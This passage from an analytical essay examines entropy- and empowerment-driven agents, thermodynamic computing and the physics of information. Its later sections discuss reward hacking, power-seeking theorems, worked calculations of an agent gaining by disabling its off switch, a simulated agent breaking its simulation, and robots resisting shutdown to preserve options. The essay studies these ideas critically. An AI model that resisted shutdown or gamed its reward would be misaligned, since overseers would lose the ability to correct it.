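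Rewarding agents for changing their beliefs can fail in a different way. In another of Viteri and colleagues' examples, an agent can learn four unknown bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. If its reward is the total amount by which its probabilities change, learning all four at once earns 1.875 points, while learning three separately earns 1 point each, for a total of 3. This is reward hacking, because the agent gets a higher score for learning by learning less. Rewarding the agent for the information it gains avoids this problem, because four bits are then worth more than three.

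The occupancy principle has its own trap, which explains why its agents take the revealing action only one time in three in the five-state example. At the start, an agent can *read* or make *noise*. Reading takes it to one of two states, determined by an unknown bit fixed in advance, so arriving there reveals the bit. Making noise takes it to one of two other states at random and reveals nothing. In either case, the agent then stays where it is forever with only one action available, so all the entropy comes from the first step.

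Let p be the probability that the agent reads. The entropy of its choice is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). Reading has a certain result in any given world and adds no further entropy, while making noise adds ln 2. If choices and outcomes have equal weight, the agent maximises

J(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + (1 − p) ln 2

Setting the derivative to zero gives

ln[(1 − p)/p] − ln 2 = 0

so (1 − p)/p = 2, and p = 1/3. The entropy is then ln 3, or 1.10 nats, compared with zero for an agent that always reads. The reason is easy to see. There are three possible paths, one through reading and two through noise, and the agent spreads its probability evenly over them. If noise could lead to 99 states instead of two, it would read only 1% of the time.

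Discounting makes no difference, because nothing after the first step adds entropy. Someone trying to work out the bit from the agent's records would be right when the agent had read it and would otherwise have to guess, so they would be wrong a third of the time overall.

Defenders of the occupancy principle could again set β, the weight on outcomes, to zero. With the weight on choices at 1, the general solution is p = 1/(1 + 2^β), so the agent would read half the time. It would no longer prefer noise, but it would still have no preference for finding out the bit. The same happens if the agent measures unpredictability by its own beliefs. Since it does not know the bit, reading and noise look equally unpredictable to it, and it chooses each half the time.

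They could also deny that this is a failure, because the principle requires only that agents seek varied paths, not that they learn. That answer protects the occupancy principle but not the claim that entropy explains curiosity. Different hardware would not help either, because a thermodynamic computer that used its own physical noise to maximise the same quantity would also read the bit one time in three.

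## Do the energy costs of knowledge separate living systems from machines?

Kiefer treats knowledge as an energetic constraint in every physical system. Organisms and machines might differ in the energy their knowledge requires. An animal has to find the energy to learn where food is and to remember it, whereas a computer file can sit on any disk and seems to require none. The strongest form of this idea, which Kiefer does not adopt, is that only living systems face real energetic limits on what they know.

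### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information must give off heat. Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1, and a machine resets it to 0 whatever it held before. The cell's entropy falls from 1 bit to zero. By the second law, the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the cell loses, so the cell must release heat of at least

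Q = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Erasing a gigabyte at this limit would release about 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ joules. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, give the general version, in which any process that lowers a system's entropy by n bits must release at least n times as much heat.

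The limit applies to erasing information, not to keeping it. A memory stick can hold files for years without power. The argument for the limit includes no premise about life, and physicists have tested the limit on inanimate objects. *Evolutionary design of thermodynamic logic gates and their heat emission* (2026) cites an experimental verification from 2012 and a test from 2016 on single magnetic memory bits.

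### The cost of useless memories

A second result links energy to the quality of a system's memory. *The thermodynamics of prediction* (Still, Sivak and colleagues, 2012) considers a system that responds to a changing external signal, such as a molecule in a cell whose surroundings fluctuate. The system's state s carries some information about the signal's present value x, and usually less about its next value x′. The difference, which the paper calls nostalgia, is memory that does not help predict the next value.

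They proved that nostalgia wastes energy. When the signal changes from x to x′, it does work on the system. Some of that work remains available as free energy, and the rest is lost. Averaged over many runs, the free energy is

F = average energy − kT × H(s|x)

At the moment the signal changes, the system has not yet reacted, so its average energy rises by exactly the work done. Subtracting the gain in free energy from the work leaves only the entropy terms:

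wasted work = kT × [H(s|x′) − H(s|x)] = kT × [I(s; x) − I(s; x′)]

with entropy and information in nats. The right-hand side is the nostalgia times kT.

For example, a sensor might record whether a lamp is on. If the lamp is on half the time and has a 10% chance of switching at each step, the sensor holds 1 bit about the lamp's present state but only 0.53 bits about its next state. The other 0.47 bits are nostalgia, and at 300 kelvin they waste 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per step. If the lamp had a 50% chance of switching at each step, the whole bit would be useless for prediction and the waste would rise to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If the lamp never switched, there would be no waste from this source. These figures are minimums because the sensor may lose more energy as it settles into its new state.

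Still and colleagues use the result to tighten Landauer's limit. A device that keeps a memory must release heat for every bit it erases and also for its nostalgia, so it can approach the limit only if everything it remembers helps it predict. They draw their examples from biology, but the proof covers any device that fits its assumptions. It assumes that the system does not influence the signal, so the theorem describes a passive sensor better than an animal or a robot that acts on its surroundings. *Prediction and Power in Molecular Sensors* (2017) points out that the proof also assumes the system's free energy falls as the sensor settles towards thermal equilibrium.

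The strong claim therefore fails. Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, note that the newer thermodynamic bounds also apply to every physical computer, random or deterministic. A machine that erased information using less energy than Landauer's limit, without a compensating increase in entropy elsewhere, could revive the claim, but it would also overturn the second law.

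### Information that keeps a system going

A more promising claim is that information matters to a system only if losing it would threaten the system's existence. A bird that forgets where it hid its food may starve, while a laptop that loses a saved novel works as well as before. Kolchinsky and Wolpert turned this idea into a test. They use "syntactic information" for any statistical link between a system and its environment, and "semantic information" for the part that helps the system continue to exist.

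To apply the test, a researcher chooses a system, an environment, a length of time and a measure of how well the system survives, called its viability. The researcher then compares the system's normal viability with what it would be if the link between system and environment had been scrambled at the start, and the loss is the value of the information.

Their examples show how this works:

- Swapping rocks between fields makes them no more likely to crumble within a year, so a rock's information about its field has almost no value.
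- Moving a hurricane to another stretch of warm ocean under cool air makes little difference to it over the next hour, even though it needs a constant flow of energy.
- Moving food-hiding birds to unfamiliar forests leaves them unable to find their stores, and more of them die within the year.

The hurricane is the most instructive example for Kiefer's account of life as fire, because it sustains itself for a while but has hardly any information that matters to it.

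Scrambling all the information at once does not show which of it matters, so Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble only part of it and look for the smallest amount the agent can keep without changing its viability. In their simulation, food lies in one of five places in a row, and the agent starts in the middle with 2.32 bits (log₂ 5) of information, enough to know exactly where the food is. The agent can eat anything within one place of itself, so it needs to know only whether the food is at the far left, at the far right or in one of the three middle places. These cases have probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, which gives an entropy of 1.37 bits, so about 59% of the agent's information is meaningful.

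Meaningful information can bring an agent far more energy than it takes to acquire. For example, a hamburger containing a million joules might be in one of two places, when the agent has time to visit only one. Knowing the right place gains the agent half a million joules on average, while the minimum energy needed to acquire that bit is again 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The energy needed to acquire knowledge is therefore a very poor measure of its importance.

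### Could a machine pass?

Kolchinsky and Wolpert designed the test for any physical system and mention robots as possible cases. Simulated agents can pass it too. *Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) reports an experiment that scrambled what a simulated forager could sense about the direction of its food. The forager could lose some of this information without harm, but past a threshold its viability fell.

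A battery-powered robot is a harder case. If its charger is in one of four rooms and the robot has enough charge to visit only one, it will always recharge as long as it remembers the right room. Scrambling its memory lowers its viability, measured as the chance of staying charged, from 1 to 0.25, so the robot passes for the same reason as the bird.

However, the measure that Kolchinsky and Wolpert mainly use gives the opposite result. They define viability as minus the entropy of the system's state, because a living body occupies a tiny fraction of the arrangements its atoms could take. Suppose a charged robot later roams evenly over 64 positions, while one with a flat battery stands still in one of the four rooms. If we count only the robot's position and whether it has charge, its entropy is 6 bits with a good memory but only 3.8 bits with a scrambled one, because it then usually ends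 up motionless. By this measure, the robot's knowledge of its charger harms it. A dead bird decomposes into a vast number of possible arrangements, but a robot with a flat battery stays intact and can be plugged in again, like Nave's control centre after a blackout.

The outcome thus depends on what counts as the robot's survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the researcher chooses the viability measure and discuss an alternative, the chance of remaining in a working state. They reply that questions about existence apply to any system, unlike questions about an ordinary goal, and that almost every other goal depends on existence.

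A data centre passes this test in part, because only some of its information helps to keep it running. If someone scrambled the link between its thermometers and its cooling system, its processors could overheat and shut down within the hour. Its language model's knowledge of French grammar would not help over that hour, since the fans would turn just as well without it. Over several years the grammar might help to keep the data centre running, because customers would abandon a model that wrote bad French and the owner might close the building. But it would help only through people who decide whether to pay for it.

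A similar argument would make much human knowledge meaningless. A woman who forgot every string quartet she had ever heard would probably live just as long, yet the music may matter to her more than many facts that keep her alive. The test measures how much information contributes to survival, which is only one way it can matter.

Jaeger would reject the robot whatever the test showed. He holds that putting an algorithm in a robot body does not give it agency, because its goals still come from outside. Kolchinsky and Wolpert deliberately ignore where a system came from and look only at how it behaves in its environment. A robot that depended on its own knowledge to keep working would count against the claim that only organisms have information that matters to them. Defenders of the claim would need to explain why running out of power is not a kind of death. The best explanation seems to be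 that the robot does not have to rebuild its own body, but then the boundary between organisms and machines depends on self-production, and the energy that knowledge requires adds little to it.

### Are brains closer to the physical limit?

*The Thermodynamic Limits of Intelligence* (Frankel, 2022) reports the physicist David Wolpert's view that neither brains nor digital chips come anywhere near Landauer's limit. The brain uses about 20% of the calories a person consumes, despite strong evolutionary pressure to use less energy. Wolpert attributes the gap from Landauer's limit to other constraints, such as the need to build brains from noisy neurons and computers from a particular kind of transistor.

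On a diet of 2,000 kilocalories a day, the brain's 20% share comes to about 20 watts. If the brain has 10¹⁴ synapses and each receives one signal a second, each signal uses about 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules. A chip that uses 1,000 watts to perform 2 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second uses 5 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. These numbers are rough, and a signal at a synapse differs from a multiplication, but by this count both are about a hundred million times above the limit. *Thermodynamic Diffusion Inference with Minimal Digital Conditioning* (2026) puts the gap for current AI at nine orders of magnitude.

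Parts of living cells do much better. The molecule ATP, which powers most of a cell's machinery, releases about half an electronvolt when it splits, enough to erase 28 bits at Landauer's limit. Still and colleagues cite molecular motors that convert nearly all of this energy into movement when they work against the greatest load they can bear.

But experimental electronics also come closer to the limit than the brain's synapses. In *Taming non-equilibrium thermal fluctuations in subthreshold CMOS circuits*, Freitas, Massarelli and colleagues (2026) calculated that their noise-generating circuits could produce a random sample using about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (Amico, Jelinčič and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip called Z1 that should use about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules to update all of its roughly 250,000 elements once. Both groups work at Extropic, an American company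 that designs such hardware.

| Process | Energy (joules) | Multiple of Landauer's limit at 300 K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Splitting one ATP molecule | 8 × 10⁻²⁰ | 28 |
| One random sample from a noise circuit (calculated) | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 5,200 |
| Updating one element of Z1 (estimated) | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 420,000 |
| One signal at one synapse (rough) | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | 70 million |
| One operation on an AI chip (rough) | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 170 million |

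A brain may still get more useful thought from each joule, since a single synaptic signal could do the work of many operations on a chip. Researchers could test this by comparing the energy that people and machines use on the same tasks. Even a large advantage would be a difference of degree that engineers might overcome, and it would not explain why efficiency should produce motives. *The thermodynamic freedom of a thermodynamic computer* (2026) describes a thermodynamic computer trained to recognise handwritten digits. Gradually feeding in the images brought the computer to within about 40% of a thermodynamic limit on its efficiency without making it less accurate, so a machine can do the same task equally well at quite different levels of efficiency.

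### Computers that use noise

Kiefer's own criterion is how a system uses its energy, not how much it uses. Physical fluctuations must carry out the system's thinking, as they do in thermodynamic computing. Kiefer considers this kind of computing enough for artificial life on a small scale, so the details of existing thermodynamic computers are directly relevant to the argument.

In the design that Amico and colleagues describe, each element of the chip is in one of two states, +1 or −1, and keeps flipping at random. Its neighbours influence it through adjustable connections. If its own bias and the influences of its neighbours add up to u, its next state is +1 with probability

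1 / (1 + exp(−2u))

With u = 0 the element behaves like a fair coin, and with u = 0.5 it is +1 about 73% of the time. The chip alternates between updating one half of its elements and updating the other. If the connections are the same in both directions, the patterns of states come to follow a Boltzmann distribution, in which low-energy patterns are the most common. A user fixes some of the elements as inputs and reads the answer from others. No part of the chip has to calculate the probabilities of the possible answers, because the elements take up each pattern in proportion to its probability.

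Such elements need a source of noise. Freitas and colleagues built one from pairs of transistors running at very low voltage. Electrons cross the transistors at random moments, which makes the voltages fluctuate. Control voltages set how large the fluctuations are and how strongly they are correlated between different parts of the circuit. The measurements agreed well with a physical model. Heat-driven fluctuations supplied about 70% of the signal's power. Most of the rest came from slow changes in how well the transistors conduct, which researchers usually attribute to material defects.

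Normal Computing, another American company, has built two devices. *Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications* (Melanson, Abu Khater and colleagues, 2023) describes the first, a circuit board with eight connected cells. The second is a chip called CN101. *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026), an article from ARIA, the British agency that helped to fund the work, says that the chip passed its first test but that it is unclear how far the approach can scale.

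By Kiefer's criterion, the probabilistic computer described in *First hardware demonstration of a continuous-state probabilistic computer with programmable energy-defined sampling* (Chao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) is an ordinary digital machine, not the further example the paper's title suggests. Its elements can take any value between 0 and 1, instead of just 0 or 1. But it runs on a reprogrammable digital chip and gets its randomness from a digital circuit that computes each "random" number from earlier ones.

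| Device | What its builders made | What they showed on it | What remains calculated, simulated or planned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight-cell board | A circuit board | Sampling from bell curves, inverting matrices | Larger versions for AI |
| CN101 | A chip, in June 2025 | It produced data in August 2025 | Energy savings of up to 1,000 times |
| Extropic's noise circuits | Circuits with two and three fluctuating voltages | Controllable, correlated noise | Energy per sample, use in a large computer |
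| Z1 | A design | Nothing on the chip, since all demonstrations ran in software | Speed and energy use |
| Continuous probabilistic computer | A program for a digital chip | Factorising a number, restoring damaged images | A physical source of noise |

The largest promised energy savings come from calculations and simulations. In *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*, Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025) base their case for Extropic's approach on an analysis of a whole system they propose. Simulations cited by Amico and colleagues suggest that such devices could do some tasks with a ten-thousandth or even a millionth of the energy graphics processors use. *Thermodynamic Diffusion Inference with Minimal Digital Conditioning* calculates a theoretical ten-million-fold energy saving for one kind of image generator.

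So physical noise already does some computing in working hardware, though at a very small scale. If this is enough for a minimal kind of life, the two-voltage circuit should count as minimally alive. But the circuit does nothing that resembles wanting. On Kiefer's account, failing to get what one wants drives a motive onwards, as when someone finds the fridge empty and goes to the shop. The circuit's voltages fluctuate around their average whatever happens elsewhere. Noise that carries out a computation therefore does not seem sufficient for a motive, even as Kiefer describes motives.

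### What physical noise adds

The clearest benefit of physical noise is that it saves hardware and energy. Freitas and colleagues explain that a digital computer needs thousands of transistors to generate pseudo-random numbers, and that this takes about as much energy as an operation such as addition. Kiefer also mentions this energy use. The savings give engineers a good reason to use noise, but an efficient source of random numbers has no obvious connection with having motives.

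Physical noise is also harder to predict than the output of a digital generator, which follows entirely from its starting value, the seed. Suppose an agent tosses a virtual coin a thousand times using a generator with a 64-bit seed. To an observer who knows the program but not the seed, the sequence has at most 64 bits of entropy, compared with 1,000 bits for a fair physical coin. Someone who believes that entropy motivates agents might take this difference in path entropy seriously.

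An unpredictable source of random numbers would not change how the agent behaves. An occupancy agent calculates the value of each option from the probabilities in its policy, which are the same whichever source is used to pick the action. Such a source would also not satisfy Kiefer, who wants variability throughout the system.

The machine built by Chao and colleagues shows that the source of noise can matter little to performance. In one test, it factored 4,891 into 67 and 73 about 33,000 times as fast as a more conventional method running in software. Using continuous values on an ordinary processor accounted for a factor of about 3,000, and moving to the specialised chip added a factor of 11, with no contribution from physical noise. Chao and colleagues warn that hidden patterns in pseudo-random numbers and rounding errors can distort the results, so a poor digital generator could make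 a machine behave differently from one with physical noise. A better generator would remove that difference without making the machine alive.

Their design would also allow a direct experiment, because it separates the source of randomness from the part that shapes it into the required distribution. Researchers could give the same learning agent a badly specified reward and run it first with digital randomness, then with thermal noise. Kiefer expects entropic motivation usually to prevent short-sighted reward hacking. If the two sources had the same statistics and the agent hacked its reward much less often with thermal noise, this would be striking evidence for Kiefer. Equal rates of hacking would be evidence against any practical effect of physical noise at that scale. Kiefer could still reply that the noise had not spread through enough of the system, so a fair test would need to specify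 in advance how much is enough.

### A language model on a noisy chip

The easiest way to run a language model on thermodynamic hardware would be to keep most of the model digital. *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. A graphics processor runs the neural network, and a probabilistic computer does the random sampling. In a language model, the network might give "tea" a probability of 60% and "coffee" 40%. Physical noise would then determine which word appeared, but everything the model had learned about drinks would be in those probabilities. Many users also set their models to always choose the most likely word, in which case the noise would have no effect.

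A more thorough approach would let noise drive the whole computation. *Generative thermodynamic computing* (2025) describes a simulated device whose natural motion turns noise into structured data without a separate neural network to guide it. A language model that worked this way would come much closer to what Kiefer requires.

Engineers would still try to make the noisy version behave like the digital one. Amico and colleagues divide a program that involves chance into steps and train a small part of the chip to imitate each one. Errors can build up across the steps, so they retrain the parts to make the whole program more accurate. With perfect training, the chip would produce each output with the same probability as the original program. If the digital language model cheated on a third of its tests, so would the noisy one. Kiefer might have to say that moving the model to the chip had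 given it motives, even though it behaved no differently and people were no safer with it.

The move might also remove a benefit Kiefer expects, that truly motivated systems could not easily share their knowledge. Amico and colleagues describe the chip's basic random update as an instruction set, and engineers can program the chip's connections. If the chips were reliable enough, a company could load the same connections into thousands of them. Each chip would compute using noise, but the model would survive the loss of any one chip. A system could therefore meet Kiefer's condition about noise without being mortal.

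It is also unclear whether the noise would represent anything to the model itself. Wolpert and Korbel show that the same physical system can often count as performing many different computations, depending on how one translates its states into symbols. The designers of a computer choose that translation in advance, whether the chip is thermodynamic or digital.

No designer chose what a brain's signals mean, so their meaning must come from something else. One plausible source is the role the signals play in keeping the body alive. An experimenter could test for that role by scrambling particular signals and seeing whether the animal still found food. The same experiment would work on a robot that had to find its charger, whether its chips used thermal noise or suppressed it.

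## Would an entropy-driven agent be good for people?

A robot that has to find its charger also has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. AI researchers worry about this with any capable agent, because being switched off would usually make its goals harder to achieve. The problem seems especially serious for an agent that wants to keep its own future varied. Some researchers nevertheless hope that such agents would be good for people, either because they would value people's freedom or because they would depend on people.

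### Why most goals favour staying on

A goal is instrumentally convergent if achieving it helps with a wide range of other goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, made this idea precise for reinforcement learning. They measure the power an agent has in a state s by how well it could do from there, averaged over possible rewards:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

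R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V*(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent could collect from s onwards. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent cannot change, and the factor in front keeps the result finite. If each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, permanent shutdown has a POWER of 1/2, because the agent is stuck with whatever reward that state carries. Under the same assumption, a room with three states has a POWER of 3/4 if the agent can move freely between them, because it can go to the best one and stay there.

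The main theorems do not depend on that choice of probabilities. Suppose an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward must either shut down for ever or enter the three-state room. If any four different rewards are distributed over the four states in every possible way, shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of the 24 arrangements, and staying on is best in the other 18. The general proof relies on swapping rewards. Wherever shutdown is best, exchanging its reward with that of a state in the room produces an arrangement where staying on is best, so staying on is best in at least as many arrangements as shutdown.

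The original theorems cover only optimal policies in worlds with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the results to many other ways of making decisions, including any that depend on the expected utility of outcomes. Turner and colleagues state that they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power, and they only conjecture that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others. They also show that an action leading to more POWER is not always more likely to be optimal. In one of their examples, an action leads to a state with more POWER than the alternative (3/4 against 2/3), but it is the best choice for only a third of randomly drawn rewards.

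Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to judging how likely an action is by counting the arrangements of values that favour it. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options greatly increases the number of arrangements that favour a crime, but it does not make Thorstad more likely to commit one. Similarly, an AI system acts on the values it has, and developers do not choose rewards at random. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) also finds that inferring dangerous resistance to shutdown from convergent goals requires substantial further assumptions.

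Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but warn that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. I think Thorstad is right that the theorems predict little about a system whose training we know something about. The theorems are more useful as a warning to anyone who chooses a reward carelessly.

### When options are the goal

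Thorstad's objection does not apply to an agent that maximises entropy. For a reward maximiser, staying on is a means to something else, and a designer could in principle choose one of the 6 arrangements of rewards in which shutdown is best. An occupancy agent that values only the entropy of its actions has no reward to rearrange, and shutdown is worth zero to it, the lowest value possible. An agent that seeks empowerment, the variety of outcomes it can control, also loses all of it when it shuts down.

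Such an agent also has a larger appetite for options. The table compares rooms of different sizes, where the agent can move from any state to any other or stay put:

| States in the room | Reward arrangements that favour staying on | Value to an occupancy agent (nats, γ = 0.9) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 10 | 91% | 23.0 |
| 100 | 99% | 46.1 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 69.1 |

If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the best reward averages 0.990 in a room with 100 states and 0.999 in a room with 1,000, so a reward maximiser gains little from the larger room. The occupancy agent gains as much from going from 100 states to 1,000 as from going from 10 to 100.

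This matters for safety because an occupancy agent could gain by disabling its off switch. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 always has four actions, and at each step there is a 1% chance that someone will switch it off for good. If it leaves the switch alone, its future is worth ln 4 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or 69.7 nats. With the switch disabled, its future would be worth 138.6 nats. The agent would still gain if disabling the switch took 34 steps in which it had no choice of action and could still be switched off.

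A programmer could prevent this by leaving tampering off the list of actions, or by making it fatal. Either works in a simulation, but in the real world the agent might disable the switch in a way that nobody had thought to list.

Thorstad describes a more inventive remedy, which replaces the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. Thorstad intends this as a dilemma for Turner and colleagues. If agents really move towards states that offer more options, people can lure them into Dreamland and the danger is easy to fix. If a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike, then counting states is a poor way to predict what it will do.

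Dreamland would lure an occupancy agent. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent would choose a Dreamland with ten actions over a working life with four at odds of about 3,800 to 1. But it would go there as soon as it could, before doing anything useful, though it might first try to secure Dreamland's power supply.

Wissner-Gross has linked the pursuit of open futures with control. In a 2013 io9 interview, *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, Wissner-Gross suggested that intelligence may emerge from the effort to take control of all possible futures, and described this as the reverse of the usual story, in which a machine becomes intelligent and then tries to take over the world. Wissner-Gross added that AIs "may be fundamentally antithetical to being boxed", meaning confined. In an early simulation, an agent on a pogo stick found it could break the simulation by pushing up and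 down in a particular pattern, which Wissner-Gross compared to an AI escaping from its box.

The pogo stick is weak evidence about escape, since the agent had no concept of being in a simulation. It does suggest that an entropy seeker can exploit a faulty simulation much as a reward seeker exploits a faulty reward. When the interviewer asked whether a superintelligence of this kind would be friendly, Wissner-Gross said there was no universal answer yet, but that cooperation should emerge wherever it opens up more futures than competition does.

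### Does one agent's power cost another's?

An agent can gain options without taking any from people. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all like the same toppings, and each is so meek that they would go along with anyone who suggested something else. Each therefore has complete power over the pizza. Conflict arises when people want different things and will not give way, because one friend can then be sure of getting a topping only if the others cannot veto it.

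Tarsney expects an agent to be most drawn to power when it has a good chance of near-absolute power, since being able to bring about almost any outcome would serve almost any goal. When many agents compete, seeking power is risky and rules out pleasant options such as a quiet private life, so power's general usefulness is a much weaker reason to expect an agent to seek it.

Thorstad also reports the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's point that disempowering humanity might close off options by leaving an agent with fewer others to interact with. People therefore both add to and limit the variety available to an entropy-driven agent. Which effect matters more depends on how the agent's objective accounts for them.

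### The agent that freed its pet

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues simulated an agent that left a fence open for its pet. The pet moved at random, and a lever in one corner of the arena opened and closed the fence, which restricted the pet but not the agent. The researchers included the pet's location in the agent's state, so the pet's movements were among the outcomes whose entropy the agent could value.

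When β, the weight on outcomes, was zero, the fence was open about half the time and the pet spent most of its time on the side where it started. As β rose, the agent left the fence open for longer, and when β equalled the weight on the agent's own actions, the pet roamed the whole arena. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism because the agent gave up some variety in its own actions by leaving the lever alone.

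A pet standing against the closed fence might have six possible moves, with an entropy of 1.79 nats if it chooses among them at random. Opening the fence would give it nine moves and raise the entropy to 2.20 nats. An agent with a β of 1 gains the difference of 0.41 nats whenever the pet is in that position.

But the agent would gain just as much from a ball that bounced about at random. If the pet walked calmly to its basket every evening, the agent would gain nothing from its freedom and would do better to startle it into running around. The agent values the pet's unpredictability, and this coincides with the pet's freedom only because the researchers made the pet move at random. They also included the pet in the agent's state. Otherwise, the agent would have had no reason to open the fence for the pet.

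### Helping people keep their options open

Empowerment avoids the problem of the bouncing ball because it counts only the variety that someone controls. A robot could therefore maximise a person's empowerment instead of its own. In 2017 Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed empowerment as a replacement for the three laws of robotics, Isaac Asimov's rules for keeping fictional robots safe. Turner and colleagues cite this work and two other studies as showing that maximising human empowerment produces helpful behaviour. They also cite a study in which an agent that minimised a human's empowerment behaved as an adversary.

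Maximising a person's empowerment is attractive because the robot does not have to guess what the person wants. A robot that clears a blocked hallway is useful whether the person is going to the kitchen or the front door. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proves that maximising a person's long-run empowerment guarantees a minimum level of reward on average, if people act to maximise some reward and all ways of distributing reward over the states are equally likely.

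However, the average covers every possible goal, while real people have particular ones. An example in Tarsney's paper shows how much this matters, although Tarsney uses it to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power can suit agents with unknown goals.

Suppose a woman will go on holiday to one of five places, chosen at random. A helper can let her strike one place off the list, which gives the other four a probability of 1/4 each, or let her favour one place, which gives it a probability of 3/7 and the others 1/7 each. If she wants to see Venice and does not care about the rest, she should favour Venice, because that gives her a 43% chance of going there, compared with 25% if she strikes off another place. If she dreads one place and likes the rest, she should strike it off. Her empowerment is 0.32 bits if she can strike a place off and 0.19 bits if she can favour one. A helper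 that maximises her empowerment will therefore always let her strike one off, even if all she wants is to see Venice.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models that help people write code. Its method, Empower, trains the assistant to complete text only while the text is predictable. For example, the assistant might stop before the combined probability of the words it adds falls below 50%. If the next four words have probabilities of 99%, 98%, 95% and 90%, their combined probability is 83%. A fifth word with a probability of 40% would lower that to 33%, so the assistant stops after four. The assistant therefore writes the routine code and leaves the design decisions, where many continuations are plausible, to the person. This is a sensible division of labour, but predictable text can still matter. If programmers often make the same security mistake,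 that mistake is predictable, and the assistant may write it for them.

Helping one person can also harm another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant serving one user can take options away from a bystander. For example, a robot that moves boxes out of its owner's way might stack them in front of a neighbour's door.

Adding up everyone's empowerment would not be enough to make the assistant fair. Suppose one person can reach 64 outcomes (6 bits) and another only 2 (1 bit). If the assistant could change this to 16 outcomes (4 bits) and 8 (3 bits), the total would still be 7 bits, so it would be indifferent between the two. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes a measure of human power that tries to solve such problems by taking account of how power is distributed across people and over time. The measure also allows for people's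 limited rationality, so that the robot offers a large but not overwhelming number of options and thinks carefully before offering harmful ones. Each addition seems reasonable, but relies on a judgement about what is good for people that the entropy formula does not supply.

An entropy-driven agent might still resist being switched off. Suppose a woman can reach 64 outcomes with a robot's help and 8 without it. Switching the robot off would reduce her empowerment by 3 bits, so a robot designed to preserve her future options would have a reason to stop her. *A Fair Objective* acknowledges that the robot may seek power, but calls it debatable whether this is a problem if people's power grows along with the robot's. The woman might well object that she wanted the robot to stop. She might also want to marry, take a vow or finish a book, and each of these closes off options she is happy to lose.

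### Would vulnerable agents come to care?

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, hope that agents could care about people without anyone specifying care as their goal. Kiefer and Polani are among the co-authors. They start from two facts about living in the physical world. An agent is part of its environment, so the environment can damage its senses, its limbs and even its way of making decisions. And unless it keeps acting to prevent it, it will drift into a state from which it cannot recover. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

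1. A vulnerable, mortal agent has to maintain itself.
2. Over a long period, the best way to do this is to keep many futures open and under control, which means maximising empowerment.
3. Other agents affect which futures stay open, so the agent needs a good model of them and of what they need.
4. Agents that cooperate can reach more futures than agents that work alone or fight, so helping others pays.
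5. The boundary of the self depends on what an agent can reliably predict and coordinate with, so reliable partners can become part of what it looks after.

At the fourth step, cooperation has to benefit the agent, and the fifth step builds on this because the agent extends itself only to partners that coordinate well with it. Christov-Moore and colleagues limit the claim to "sufficiently interdependent" settings and say that treating empowerment as a contest is *frequently* a mistake. The cases that worry people most lie outside those limits. Farmers took good care of their plough horses while they needed them, but kept far fewer once they had tractors. An AI system that could run its own power stations and repair its own machines might likewise have little need for people.

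Shared vulnerability and a good model of others may not be enough to make an agent care for them. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite an experiment with simulated agents that each had to keep their bodies within safe limits to survive. Agents that could only observe a partner's condition did not care for the partner. Care appeared only when an agent's own drive included the partner's departure from its safe range. Christov-Moore and colleagues take this as support for the idea that care comes from extending the self to others. But someone had to build that extension into the agents, which is close to specifying care as a goal.

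They also argue that mortal agents would learn to be cautious about anything they cannot undo, and so would avoid drastic gambles, which would be valuable in a powerful system. But for the agent, nothing is harder to undo than its own end, so the same caution would give it a reason to resist being switched off. Christov-Moore and colleagues admit that agents with a drive to persist might resist shutdown or correction, but reply that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous. They add that vulnerable agents may accept correction more readily because they share our priorities, which seems possible if the agent expects to survive the correction.

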